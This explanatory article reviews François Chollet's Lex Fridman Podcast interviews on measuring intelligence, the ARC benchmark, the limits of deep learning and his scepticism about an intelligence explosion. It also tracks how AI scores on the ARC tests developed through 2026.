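# François Chollet on the Lex Fridman Podcast: the limits of deep learning, the measure of intelligence, and the intelligence explosion

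## What are the two interviews, and what does a reader need to know first?

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who wrote Keras, a free software library for building neural networks. He gave two long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, hosted by Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT. The first, episode 38, *François Chollet: Keras, Deep Learning, and the Progress of AI*, came out on 14 September 2019. The second, episode 120, *François Chollet: Measures of Intelligence*, came out at the end of August 2020. In them, Chollet sets out most of his position on what intelligence is, where deep learning (the training of large neural networks, and the dominant way of building AI) falls short of it, and why an AI that improves itself would not suddenly surpass its makers.

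Chollet worked at Google at the time of both interviews, and the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced him in 2019 as an "outspoken, if not controversial" personality. His scepticism about deep learning was unusual because he had created Keras, a library that made it accessible to many ordinary programmers. He told Fridman in episode 38 that he began Keras in February 2015 because he wanted to work with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and could find no reusable open-source code for the kind he needed. He released it that March, when by his guess fewer than 10,000 people worked on deep learning. Keras appealed to people because it was easy to use, with a single command replacing a complicated training procedure. He joined Google about six months later to do unrelated research on image recognition, and kept working on Keras on the side. Around October 2016, the team behind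 TensorFlow, Google's own deep learning system, invited him to join them for a quarter, and he never returned to his old team.

Chollet left Google in November 2024. By then Keras had over two million users, according to Jia and Amatriain (2024) in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*, and he was to continue overseeing its roadmap. He had also started ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. It began in 2024 as an experiment to promote Chollet's test of machine intelligence, which ARC Prize (2025) describes as "relatively obscure" until then. It has since become a foundation. ARC Prize lists him as a co-founder and board member, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) still called him a co-founder in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

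He and Knoop also founded an AI company, Ndea. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reported that the company plans to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a machine searches for an explicit program that fits a few examples. Chollet recommended roughly this approach to Fridman in 2019. *Ndea*, the company's page on the site of its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of 15 and promises "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime", although Chollet had argued at length in episode 38 that science does not speed up.

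### The works in order

The argument about self-improving AI is the oldest part. Chollet's website lists an August 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, with a one-line summary that already describes science as making linear progress on exponentially growing resources. A fuller essay, dated 27 November 2017, argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion misunderstand both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. Nine days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply quotes the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion"; Chollet's website now has the softer "Implausibility". In the days between the essay and the reply, Chollet complained on Twitter that the only opposition he got was "braindead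 arguments and insults".

Fridman opens Episode 38 by asking Chollet for a controversial idea of his that drew criticism, and Chollet names the essay. His spoken version fits the softer title better, because he tells Fridman that he has no mathematical proof and only wants to question a dominant narrative. Late in the conversation he mentions an unreleased benchmark, or standard test, that he has been building on and off for a couple of years. It would compare machines with people fairly by assuming only the knowledge that humans have at birth. Chollet calls it a "fun side project", and Fridman doubts that he can do it in the next couple of years.

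*On the Measure of Intelligence* came out about two months later, in November 2019. It sets out a formal definition of intelligence and presents the finished test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. According to ARC Prize, Chollet hypothesised that existing methods could not easily beat the test, and he held a first competition in 2020 to find out.

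Episode 120 came out that August. Fridman says at the start that much of it will be about the paper, and the chapter marks confirm this. The table adds up the lengths of the chapters Fridman listed for episodes 38 and 120, in rounded minutes, leaving out a few short ones.

| Subject | Episode 38 | Episode 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion and the pace of science | 27 | – |
| Keras and TensorFlow | 17 | – |
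| Deep learning, its limits and its uses | 21 | 27 |
| Dangers of AI | 21 | – |
| Defining and testing intelligence | 16 | 97 |
| Hype and the risk of an "AI winter" | 9 | – |
| Early influences, language, mind maps | – | 19 |

Episode 38 spends 27 minutes on the intelligence explosion, including a chapter on what intelligence is, because Chollet thinks the idea of an explosion rests on a bad definition of intelligence. It is the episode to hear for the explosion and the dangers, since episode 120 has no chapter on either. Episode 120 is the one to hear for Chollet's own definition and his test, because in September 2019, when episode 38 came out, he was still describing work that outsiders could not see.

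### Networks, data and programs

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits might receive a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 brightness values. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and sets any negative sum to zero. It repeats this with the results, layer after layer, until it produces ten scores, one for each digit. The "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first.

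Training data are the examples used to set the weights. For the digits, these would be tens of thousands of pictures, each labeled with the correct digit.

Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights, and a network with a single weight shows how it works. Suppose the formula is *w* × *x*, the task is to triple a number, and the only training example is the number 2 with the answer 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 here. Because the slope is negative, raising *w* slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is a twentieth, *w* becomes 1.8 and the output 3.6. The next step gives *w* = 2.28 and an output of 4.56, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3. Real training repeats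 this process with different examples, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once.

Getting the training examples right is not much of an achievement, since a lookup table could do it. What engineers want is generalisation: good performance on cases that differ from the training examples. How much they differ is the thing to watch, and a large part of Chollet's case turns on it. Interpolation means handling a new case by its closeness to cases already seen. Imagine a network that has learned to square numbers from the examples 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and that has in effect joined the dots with straight lines. For 4.5 it gives 20.5, and the truth is 20.25, which is fine. For 100 it carries on along its last straight line and gives 1,810, and the truth is 10,000. (A real network might draw a smoother curve, but its examples tell it no more about what happens out there.)

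A hand-written symbolic program doesn't have this problem. One line of code that multiplies a number by itself gives the right answer for 4.5, for 100 and for numbers nobody has ever tried. Such programs are written as explicit rules, not trained, so somebody has to know the rules. People can write down how to square a number or work out a tax bill, but they have never managed to write down rules for recognizing a cat in a picture. Deep learning took over tasks of that kind.

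A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high score. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, was very large for its day, with 175 billion weights. It attracted attention because it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further change to its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then the word "cheese", it could continue with "fromage". It is hard to tell from a case like this whether the model has learned something new on the spot or has drawn on the French in its training text. GPT-3 was only a few months old when Fridman and Chollet discussed it for eleven minutes in episode 120, so Chollet's criticisms of language models in that interview concern the models of 2020.

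### The intelligence explosion, from Good to Chollet

The idea of an "intelligence explosion", which Chollet disputes, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

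Chollet's restatement in episode 38 requires only an AI that can solve problems in general. Building such an AI is itself a problem, so the AI can work on it, perhaps better than people can, and start tweaking its own algorithm. The improved version does the same, and the supposed result is an AI with "exponentially increasing intelligence". A loop like this, in which each improvement makes the process better at producing further improvements, is called recursive self-improvement.

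Chollet uses the word "exponentially" to describe the intelligence explosion, but Good's famous passage does not. Growth is exponential when ability multiplies by the same factor in every round of self-improvement. A machine that gained the same fixed amount of ability each year would also leave humans far behind, just later. Self-improvement alone guarantees neither exponential growth nor a machine far beyond human ability. If each round brings half the gain of the round before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, however many rounds there are. A good argument against exponential growth would therefore refute the explosion as Chollet describes it, but a slower version of Good's prediction could still be true.

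Chollet makes three main claims. The first is that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice, so skill at any one task is a poor measure of it. The second is that deep learning alone works only in situations close to its training data, and machines that generalise as widely as people do will also need explicit, rule-like programs. The third is that an AI that improves itself will not lead to an intelligence explosion, because whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

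## What did Chollet mean by intelligence, and how can it be measured?

Chollet's definition separates intelligence from skill. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he explained the difference with the example of a smart programmer who studies chess and writes a program that plays it well. For Chollet, the intelligence lies in the process of writing the program, and the program is just the result. The program can't play Go unless a human rewrites it, but the programmer could write a Go program next. Chollet also compared the program to a road between two points and the programmer to a road-building company, which can connect any two points.

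People tend to confuse intelligence with skill because, in humans, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player had to learn it within a limited lifetime and could presumably have learned something else instead. A chess computer's strength isn't evidence of this kind, because its programmers may have built the skill in from the start.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) answers the common complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something. He argues that no single task could ever have shown that a machine was intelligent, unless the task was to learn a wide range of new tasks. He suggested to Fridman that a real test for a self-driving car would be to have it learn to fly an airliner and see how much data and human help it needed.

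Fridman objected that the same argument could be repeated forever. If the programmer is more intelligent than the program, perhaps whatever produced the programmer is more intelligent still. Chollet did not dispute this, but said it does not diminish the intelligence of humans, who cope with situations quite unlike any their ancestors met.

### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that an experimenter can give a machine as much skill as desired without making it any better at learning. One way is to build in the knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other is to keep adding data. Chollet's example is a table that stores situations with good responses and, when something new comes up, returns the response for the most similar situation it holds. If a video game can supply unlimited practice, the table will eventually hold a close match for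 anything that can happen. This dense sampling would make the table an excellent player, but it would not improve the table's ability to generalise.

His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

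A fair comparison between a person and a machine therefore has to control for both priors and experience. Chollet told Fridman that in Go, experience means the games a player has played, watched or imagined. Priors are what the player had before learning Go: a sense of two-dimensional space, the idea of winning, and whatever carries over from other board games.

### The formula

Chollet turns this into an equation. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

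*Intelligence* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value the measurer places on solving it. For a human-like intelligence, tasks that matter to people get high values and all others get zero. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum runs over every curriculum that brings the system to the required skill, so a system that only sometimes reaches it loses part of its score. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience.

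Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but almost certainly not a million random digits. The priors are the fraction of the shortest program for solving the task that a programmer could leave out if they could copy from the untrained system. If they could leave out a fifth, the priors are 0.2.

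Experience is the same kind of saving, made possible by the training data and added up lesson by lesson. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first ten of a hundred lessons, the other ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. If that program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet gives an example where it fails. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both examples but fails on −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both examples and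 copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. Preparing for unexpected cases therefore requires storing extra information that seemed useless during training.

Suppose two systems, A and B, learn a task to the same level. Value and skill are both 1, and the difficulty is 0.6.

| | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |
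| System B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 |

A and B are equally good at the task, but A is twice as intelligent. If A reached that level in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.6, the same as B's. The example probably overrates B. Difficulty depends on what a system starts with, and B starts with more, so its true difficulty would likely be below 0.6. Deep Blue, the extreme case, would score near zero even on chess because it started with nearly everything it needed.

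Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems, because the formula requires the shortest program that solves each task in the scope. Finding a program that solves a task only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Proving that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that keeps running will ever stop. Chollet speaks only of a "computable approximation", and calls it "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge". In practice, he advises comparing systems that start with similar priors, fixing a level of skill, and seeing which needs less experience to reach it.

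Chollet says his definition leaves out some facets of intelligence, and he does not present it as the only right one. He wanted a definition that researchers could use. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 essay in dialogue form, praises the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently.

The third version of his test has a much simpler measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines efficiency as the number of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment, compared with the number humans need. This count is meant to stand in for data, time, computing power and risk, but a system that does an enormous calculation before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same number of moves straight away.

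### ARC and its puzzles

The original ARC, from 2019, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. He told Fridman that if engineers could see the private puzzles, they would solve them themselves and write their solutions into the program, so the results would reflect the engineers' intelligence rather than the program's.

Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, each a pair of input and output grids. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test-taker gets a new input grid and has to build the whole output grid, including working out its size. They have three attempts, and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

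In one of the puzzles Chollet prints, the grids contain a red object and a blue one. Suppose the red object moves three cells right in the first demonstration and five cells down in the second. "Move red three cells right" explains only the first. The blue object never moves, and the red object touches it in every output, so the rule that fits is "move red towards blue until they touch". If a new input has red above blue with two empty cells between them, the answer is the same grid with red two cells lower. Another puzzle requires the solver to count the different objects and pick out the most frequent.

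Solving these takes some knowledge, such as what an object is. Chollet tried to limit this to core knowledge, as described by Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard. Spelke identifies four systems that humans either have at birth or are primed to acquire very early:

- Objects: things hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by contact.
- Agents: some objects have goals. People who see one dot following another will take it for a chase, and Chollet told Fridman that babies recognise goals by three months.
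- Number: small quantities, which people can compare and add. ARC stays below about ten.
- Geometry: distance, direction, inside and outside. ARC adds symmetry and rotation.

ARC has no words, arrows, cats or dogs, since people have to learn about those. Chollet admits that the exact list of innate knowledge is still an open question, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

### How well people do, and what a score means

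In 2019 Chollet had only informal evidence of how well people did on the puzzles. Three people with high IQs had tried them, and at least one of the three had solved each puzzle. The following year he told Fridman that human performance was "closer to" 100%, and that he was about to start proper testing with psychologists at New York University.

Psychologists there later recruited 1,729 people online for *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) and gave most of them five puzzles each from the 800 public ones. With three attempts, people solved an average of 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9% and 47.8%. About one person in six solved none of the evaluation puzzles they saw. An earlier study found an average of 83.8%, but it used only 40 training puzzles.

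Roughly a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the true average is between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how those people would have done. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, though only about ten or twelve people tried each. "Close to 100%" is therefore right for a small group if only one member has to solve each puzzle, but far too high for the average person. A machine that scored 70% on the public evaluation puzzles would do better than most people but much worse than such a group.

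In August 2020 Chollet told Fridman that ARC contained some redundancy, "many imperfections", and possibly his own biases. He had found that a human is not a very good source of real novelty, and he could make only so many original puzzles in a day, so he hoped to get a wider public to write more. Entrants in the first competition had also started to anticipate what kinds of puzzles the private set might hold, which can improve a program's skill at the test without making it more intelligent.

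More seriously, Chollet admits in the paper that nobody had established the test's validity. A test is valid if it measures what it should, and psychologists check this by seeing whether its scores predict anything else, such as success at school. Without that evidence, ARC might only measure how good someone is at ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to Chollet's whole approach, on the grounds that a definition of general intelligence that relies on one class of puzzle may end up testing aptitude for that class.

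Chollet has changed his view of what passing ARC would mean. He told Fridman in 2020 that by the time machines matched people on ARC, they would probably be close to human level in general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In a later remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet calls the original ARC the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence and says that passing it shows a "non-zero" amount. The change matters because some AI models now approach or exceed human accuracy on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

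Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test. That comparison is based on cost, which Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out. He mentions computing power, time and energy only as possible additions.

### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet has long held that "general intelligence", taken literally, does not exist. In episode 38 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that all intelligence is specialised, and that humans specialise in the human experience. In his 2017 essay he supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, the third flip after two heads is as likely to be heads as tails, and no method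 of guessing can beat any other, however many earlier flips it uses.

In the essay, Chollet also imagines putting a newly made human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes with built-in expectations about having hands, a mouth that sucks, and eyes in a head that turns.

By 2019 Chollet was also using an analogy with sport to argue that the *g* factor is not evidence of an all-purpose intelligence. Psychologists use *g*, a single statistical variable, to explain why people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Chollet points out that physical tests would show the same pattern, because good sprinters tend to be good at football too. One could call the common factor "fitness", but it wouldn't be all-purpose,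 since even the fittest person couldn't fly or live on Venus.

His best evidence is about how people solve problems. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map. But Chollet cites research in which people asked for the longest route do worse than a very crude rule, always going to the farthest point next. The two problems look almost the same, but human ancestors had to find short routes.

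The sports analogy also shows how much a measure depends on the choice of tasks. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) points out that if fitness were defined as performance at an average place in the solar system, every human would score zero. We would still consider athletes fitter than most people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorem in the 2017 reply to Chollet he wrote for the institute. The theorem assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, but the real world is far more orderly than that. After a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, any sensible person expects heads again, while someone who thought all sequences were equally likely would still put the odds at 50–50.

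Yudkowsky's example of a more general learner is Laplace's rule of succession. It applies to a coin that may be biased, where every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). With no flips yet, that is 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 2/3. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule can also learn any other bias, and with a fair coin it does hardly worse than a rule that gives 50% from the start.

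A human is even more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles at a one-third chance of heads on every flip, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of the scale. It is an idealised method that could learn any pattern a short program can generate, though no real computer could run it.

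The same mathematics applies to the octopus. The part of the brain that controls movement may resemble the fixed rule, which could never adapt, or it may resemble a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner's first estimate is also 73%, but if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate drops to about 13% after a thousand flips and keeps falling. Strong priors slow such a learner down, but it can still adapt. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which is true of the brain, but notes that people have learned to drive cars and fly planes, and have walked on the Moon.

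Readers on the forum LessWrong had much the same argument in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a thread about the essay. One defended Chollet by arguing that most conceivable problems can be solved only by exhaustive search. Another replied that this matters only if all data are equally likely, and that they don't seem to be in our universe.

Chollet now largely accepts this. In the 2019 paper he notes that the theorem assumes an even spread of problems, which doesn't fit a universe with particular laws of physics. He told Fridman in 2020 that the human mind has a "pretty remarkable degree of generality", and that he doesn't think humans are anywhere near the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that humans "aren't absolutely general", and both think no mind could handle every conceivable problem.

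Chollet and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether one scale could rank all minds. Chollet thinks the choice of tasks is subjective, rejects any absolute scale, and wants to use human tasks as the reference. Yudkowsky would call a learner more general if it did well in more of the environments that the real world is likely to produce. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Chollet's formula also ranks systems once someone has chosen the tasks. A machine that could learn everything people can, from less experience and no more prior knowledge, would rank above them on either view, even if Chollet still called it specialised.

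## What did Chollet think deep learning could not do, and was that right?

Chollet's main objection to deep learning is about how networks learn. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he described a trained network as a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, which gradient descent adjusts one training example at a time. Such a network can at best interpolate between its examples, so to work in all the situations it might face, it needs examples that cover them densely. Driving and robotics would require an enormous number of examples.

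Chollet's example is sorting. Suppose a network has to put five whole numbers between 0 and 99 in order. There are 10 billion possible lists, so a million training examples cover one in ten thousand. The network learns what the sorted version of each example looks like and treats a new list much like the most similar examples. If the list contains numbers in the thousands, none of the training examples are close to it.

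A programmer can sort a list of numbers with two nested loops. The inner loop goes through the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and the outer loop repeats this until no swaps are needed. Starting from 7, 5, 3, the first pass gives 5, 3, 7 and the second gives 3, 5, 7. The same few lines of code will sort a million numbers.

Chollet said that a large network could in theory solve any problem if it had enough examples, which might mean 10,000 or "trillions and trillions". This concession makes his view hard to refute, because he can attribute any success to enough data. But researchers can test how much data a network needs.

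Some researchers also reject his use of the word "interpolation". Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new example as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training examples. Because a picture of a digit has 784 brightness values, almost no new picture is such an average, yet networks read new digits very well. Chollet answers that a network first learns a simpler space, where one direction might represent the slant of a stroke, and interpolates there. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to say in advance which cases are "close" to the training examples.

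Chollet's own test, ARC, provides some evidence that neural networks can learn from few examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles, each with a different rule, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. It helped that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training set, and that the network also trained on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations. The network scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that another small network trained from scratch has since reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard.

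### Programs as the missing half

Chollet proposed combining deep learning with program synthesis to overcome these limits. He told Fridman that program synthesis was roughly where deep learning had been before researchers understood how to train deep networks. The only real-world use he knew of was Flash Fill, an Excel feature that infers from a few examples how to reformat data such as a column of dates.

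The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. Suppose a program is a chain of steps, and each step is one of 100 operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour". There are a million programs of three steps and a trillion of six. If a neural network could use the examples to pick the five most promising operations for each step, only 15,625 six-step programs would be left to try. Once found, the program applies to any input.

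Chollet thought the successful systems of 2019 were already hybrids. Robots used neural networks to interpret camera images and hand-written software to plan. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he suggested a similar approach for GPT-3, in which the model would supply a pool of concepts and common sense and people would write explicit reasoning programs on top.

Fridman asked Chollet about the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton had argued in 2019 that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chollet agreed that this was true of the past. He complained that many papers hard-code the solution to one dataset. For example, a computer program had generated the questions in the bAbI dataset from templates, and a network built around those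 templates could answer nearly all of them without being any better at answering questions in general.

He doubted that the lesson would hold for the next 70 years, because with unlimited computation, data would become the bottleneck and researchers would have to use it more efficiently. The following year he supported this with an example from his work at Google. He had trained an image model on 350 million pictures with unreliable labels. Adding more such pictures brought quickly diminishing returns, while a smaller set labeled by people produced a better model in less time.

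Data did become a problem, but AI companies found a way to make more of it with computation. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and software can check the answers and reward the correct ones. Chollet had not allowed for this in his reply to Sutton.

The 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, the version of his test made of small games with unexplained rules, offers evidence for both men. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software that makes a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. The software raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights, which seems to support Chollet's hybrid. But ARC Prize (2026) noted that one prize-winning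 entry got its best score with all its extra machinery switched off, and by September a newer OpenAI model scored 99.9% on games that are not public, without Zeng and colleagues' software.

### What bigger language models would not do

Chollet made several predictions in 2020 that we can now check. The first was that bigger GPT models would write increasingly plausible text, but that more layers and more data would not make that text factual or consistent.

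Chollet was partly right about facts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. But OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had already shown that larger models answered more trivia questions correctly. Further training also cut the rate at which GPT-3 invented information from 41% to 21% on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

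Chollet was right about consistency for at least the next few years. He had noticed that GPT-3 could give contradictory answers when asked the same question in two ways. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that trivial changes to a prompt's layout could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that larger models were still sensitive to them.

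He also expected GPT models to write programs like those in their training data and to fail on problems they had not seen. This turned out to be wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing an unfamiliar maze game with guards, in a setup that let it run code. It wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the game. Maze solvers are common on the internet, so some of this is recall. But nobody had told the model the rules, so it had to work them out before it could put them into code.

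Chollet was wrong about how much text models could be trained on. He said that training text would be the bottleneck for GPT models, and that nobody would be able to train on 100 times more of it. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its open model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, 120 times as many. Some of that text was written by earlier models, so Chollet was right that the web alone would run short.

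He was more cautious about conversation. In 2019 he thought it would be "very, very challenging" for deep learning to keep up an enjoyable conversation for 20 minutes, but he didn't rule it out. Chatbots now do this routinely.

### Self-driving cars

Chollet said in 2019 that end-to-end driving, in which one big network turns camera images into steering commands, "wouldn't work at all", though it might manage to keep a car in its lane. A year later he had softened this view, saying that with enough data, partly from simulation, there was "nothing fundamentally wrong" with the idea, though it was inefficient. He cited a Google paper in which 30 million road situations were not enough to train a driving model, while a person needs 20 or 30 hours of practice. Someone who learned to drive in Silicon Valley can also rent a car in Tokyo and immediately handle narrower roads and traffic on the other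 side.

He thought level 4 self-driving was probably achievable and level 5 probably not. A level 4 car drives itself without human backup under certain conditions, such as within one city, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person can. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, a few weeks after the interview, so he was right about level 4. Nobody had produced a level 5 car by the end of 2025. His 2019 claim about end-to-end networks now looks the weakest. Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with such a network in 2024 and began offering robotaxi rides in Austin the next year, at first with an employee in each car.

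### How AI systems came to solve ARC

The winning program in the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles without any deep learning. It tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did far worse. In remarks quoted by Willison, Chollet says GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

The first big jump came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC with computing costs limited to $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, and had also trained it on ARC's public training puzzles. Earlier that month, ARC Prize had cited its unclaimed prize money as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

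Chollet and colleagues then released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its puzzles as more complex and demanding more generalisation. At first no system scored above 5%. The winners of the 2025 contest reached 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. They used many computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights again on the demonstrations of the puzzle it is about to solve.

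Systems without the contest's cost limits soon scored much higher. The start-up Poetiq got 54% at $30.57 a puzzle by having an existing Google model draft, check and revise solutions, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% at $77.16. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2%, according to IntuitionLabs. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's Grand Prize with 91.25% in an offline evaluation on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

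ARC-AGI-3 lasted even less time. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous" because people find the benchmark's games easy. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The table combines the early scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
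|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | – | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 54.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while another setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and that the best score in the standard setup is 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chollet said in 2020 that intelligence would need some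 continuous learning, and the gap between the setups suggests that models still have difficulty retaining what they have just worked out.

Still, 99.9% is a remarkable result by Chollet's own standard. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even once machines could finish the games. But the number of actions leaves out whatever Astra learned before its first game, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would also count.

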